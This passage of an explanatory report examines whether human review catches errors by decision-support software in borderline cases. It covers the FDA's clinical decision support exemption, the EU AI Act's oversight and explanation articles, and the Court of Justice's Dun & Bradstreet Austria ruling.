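A bank could learn more about borderline errors by approving a random sample of applicants just over the threshold for refusal. If the threshold reflects the costs of both kinds of mistake, then by the model's estimates approving these applicants costs almost the same as refusing them, so the experiment should be cheap. A hotline could not close calls at random, but it could investigate a random sample of the calls its workers meant to close. Without a check like these, an organisation that relies on human review has no good way to find out whether the review works.

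### The US exemption for clinical decision support

American law makes the ability to review a recommendation a condition for avoiding regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, which can mean that a developer needs clearance or approval before selling it. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, a law of December 2016 exempts some decision support. The software must meet four criteria:

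1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

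The FDA published a new interpretation of the criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly different version on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 6 January version moved the limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. A passage under the third still excluded such decisions, as the National Law Review pointed out, and the 29 January version deleted that wording. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways.

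Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the 29 January version, lists the information the FDA expects. Some of this information would be more useful than the rest to a doctor with a borderline case.

| Information the FDA expects | Use in a borderline case |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | Shows whether the software suits this kind of patient |
| Inputs, how to obtain them and the quality they need | Tells the doctor which facts to check |
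| How the developer built and tested the software, on which data and with what results | May reveal groups of patients for whom it does badly |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | May expose an input error, if the value looks odd |

The FDA expects much more than a bare recommendation. In one of its examples, software reads a patient's records, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. It fails the fourth criterion because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the data or the key variables behind the recommendation. A loan officer's screen that left out some of its inputs would fail for similar reasons if it were medical software.

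A compliant explanation could still leave out what decided a close case. The FDA wants developers to avoid overloading doctors by putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available as appropriate. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* interprets this as a move away from the more detailed labelling the agency previously expected. If "decision-relevant" means the factors with the largest contributions, the first screen will omit a small factor that tipped the recommendation. If it means every factor that could change this patient's recommendation, the list will be short for clear cases and long for borderline ones. In the guidance, the FDA does not say which meaning it intends, and it does not ask developers to show the margin.

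The third criterion may do more for borderline cases than the fourth. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment normally fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A developer who wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to list the alternatives when a case is close. A list would not expose a confident error, because the software would rate the right answer too improbable to include. Lists also do not guarantee scrutiny, because the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment usually followed the first diagnosis on a list even when it was wrong.

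The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is meant to help doctors do, rather than what they achieve with it. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether their design meets the criterion. Such a test would be more informative if it included wrong recommendations close to the threshold and counted how many the doctors caught.

### Urgent decisions and medical images

The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for its approach. It concludes that software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because people have less time to consider other information in an emergency.

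In its examples, the FDA would not enforce the device rules against a program that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours, it would remain a regulated device. Covington points out that the FDA has still not defined when a decision is time-critical.

Some evidence links urgency to overreliance. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. But clinicians in other experiments followed a lot of wrong advice about hypothetical patients, when nobody was in danger, so having time to check does not ensure that people will. A doctor with 40 routine results to sign may also have only a minute for each, even though no single decision is urgent.

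Software that analyses medical images falls outside the exemption for a different reason. The first criterion depends on the type of data, so this software is a device however well it explains its output. Software that works from a radiologist's written findings can qualify for the exemption, but not if it also analyses the image. The FDA applies the same rule to photographs of skin, digital pathology slides and continuous readings from a glucose monitor.

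Most of the systems in the experiments with doctors would therefore be regulated devices. Jabbour's heat maps, for instance, accompanied X-rays, so the experiment casts doubt on the idea behind the fourth criterion but did not test software that depends on that criterion. Regulated software is still allowed, but the FDA can ask for evidence of how well it performs. Good average performance would not, however, help a doctor recognise an error in a single close case.

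### Oversight and explanation under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. Three of its articles concern human review.

| Provision | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Developers make a system clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and supply instructions on its accuracy, limits and inputs | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
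| Article 14 | People overseeing a system can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | The same dates |
| Article 86 | An organisation explains the system's role and the main elements of a decision to a person whom the decision seriously affects | 2 August 2026, but see below |

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates for Articles 13 and 14, partly because the technical standards were late. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

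Article 86, which sets out the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not change it. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. On a plain reading, the right is formally in force but does not yet cover any system.

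Many existing systems may be exempt for longer. If a private lender's model is in use before the starting date, the Act will cover it only after a significant change to its design. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

Once it applies, Article 13 should help most with errors that follow a pattern. The instructions must cover foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. A loan officer could then learn which kinds of applicant the model often gets wrong. Developers must provide information relevant to explaining an output only "where applicable", and they do not have to show how close an individual case is to the threshold.

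Article 14 gives the reviewer authority to override a recommendation, which matters for someone who has private information. Hotline workers could act on what they knew partly because they were allowed to disagree. But that authority doesn't help a reviewer who cannot tell that a recommendation is wrong. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since people in Skitka's experiment still followed many of the wrong instructions after the most effective training. An organisation could satisfy the article with a trained officer, a clear set of limits and an override button, and the officer could still approve every error near the decision boundary.

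Article 86 helps the person affected by the decision rather than the officer making it, and only after the decision. That person may be better placed to find a mistake, because an applicant knows their own income and would recognise a wrong figure at once. In the loan example, however, the "main elements" of the decision would be debts, late payments and years in the job, so the explanation could comply with the law and still omit income, the one figure the applicant could correct. The right also does not cover most diagnostic software, because it applies to the Act's list of sensitive uses and not to AI in regulated products.

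### The ruling in Dun and Bradstreet Austria

European privacy law already gives some applicants a more useful right. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about a woman in Austria. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment.

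The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her personal data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two interests. National law cannot rule out access in advance.

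The court suggested, as an example, that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation is the most useful part of the judgment for borderline cases because it can show that a case was close, which a list of principal reasons under US lending rules would leave out. If a lender told an applicant that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision, the applicant would have a reason to check the income on file.

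But the lender could choose a different counterfactual. The hypothetical applicant's total was only 0.08 above the threshold, so reducing the contribution of existing debts from 0.90 to 0.81 would also have changed the result. A lender that mentioned only the debts would be truthful but would leave the mistyped income undiscovered. The closer a case is to the boundary, the more such changes the lender can choose from.

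A simpler right in the same article, the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about you, could be more effective. Another article lets people have mistakes corrected. An applicant who read the ten facts on file would find the wrong income without needing an explanation of the model. The bank could also give the loan officer the same list beside the payslip before the decision, rather than after a complaint.

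The right to information about the logic depends on how much the human reviewer contributes. It is certain only for decisions based solely on automated processing. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer really weighs the evidence, the applicant may have no claim under this part of the GDPR and would have to rely on Article 86 once it takes effect. The claim is much stronger if the officer merely approves what the model recommends, but proving it requires evidence of how the officer decides, and the file may record only that the officer agreed.
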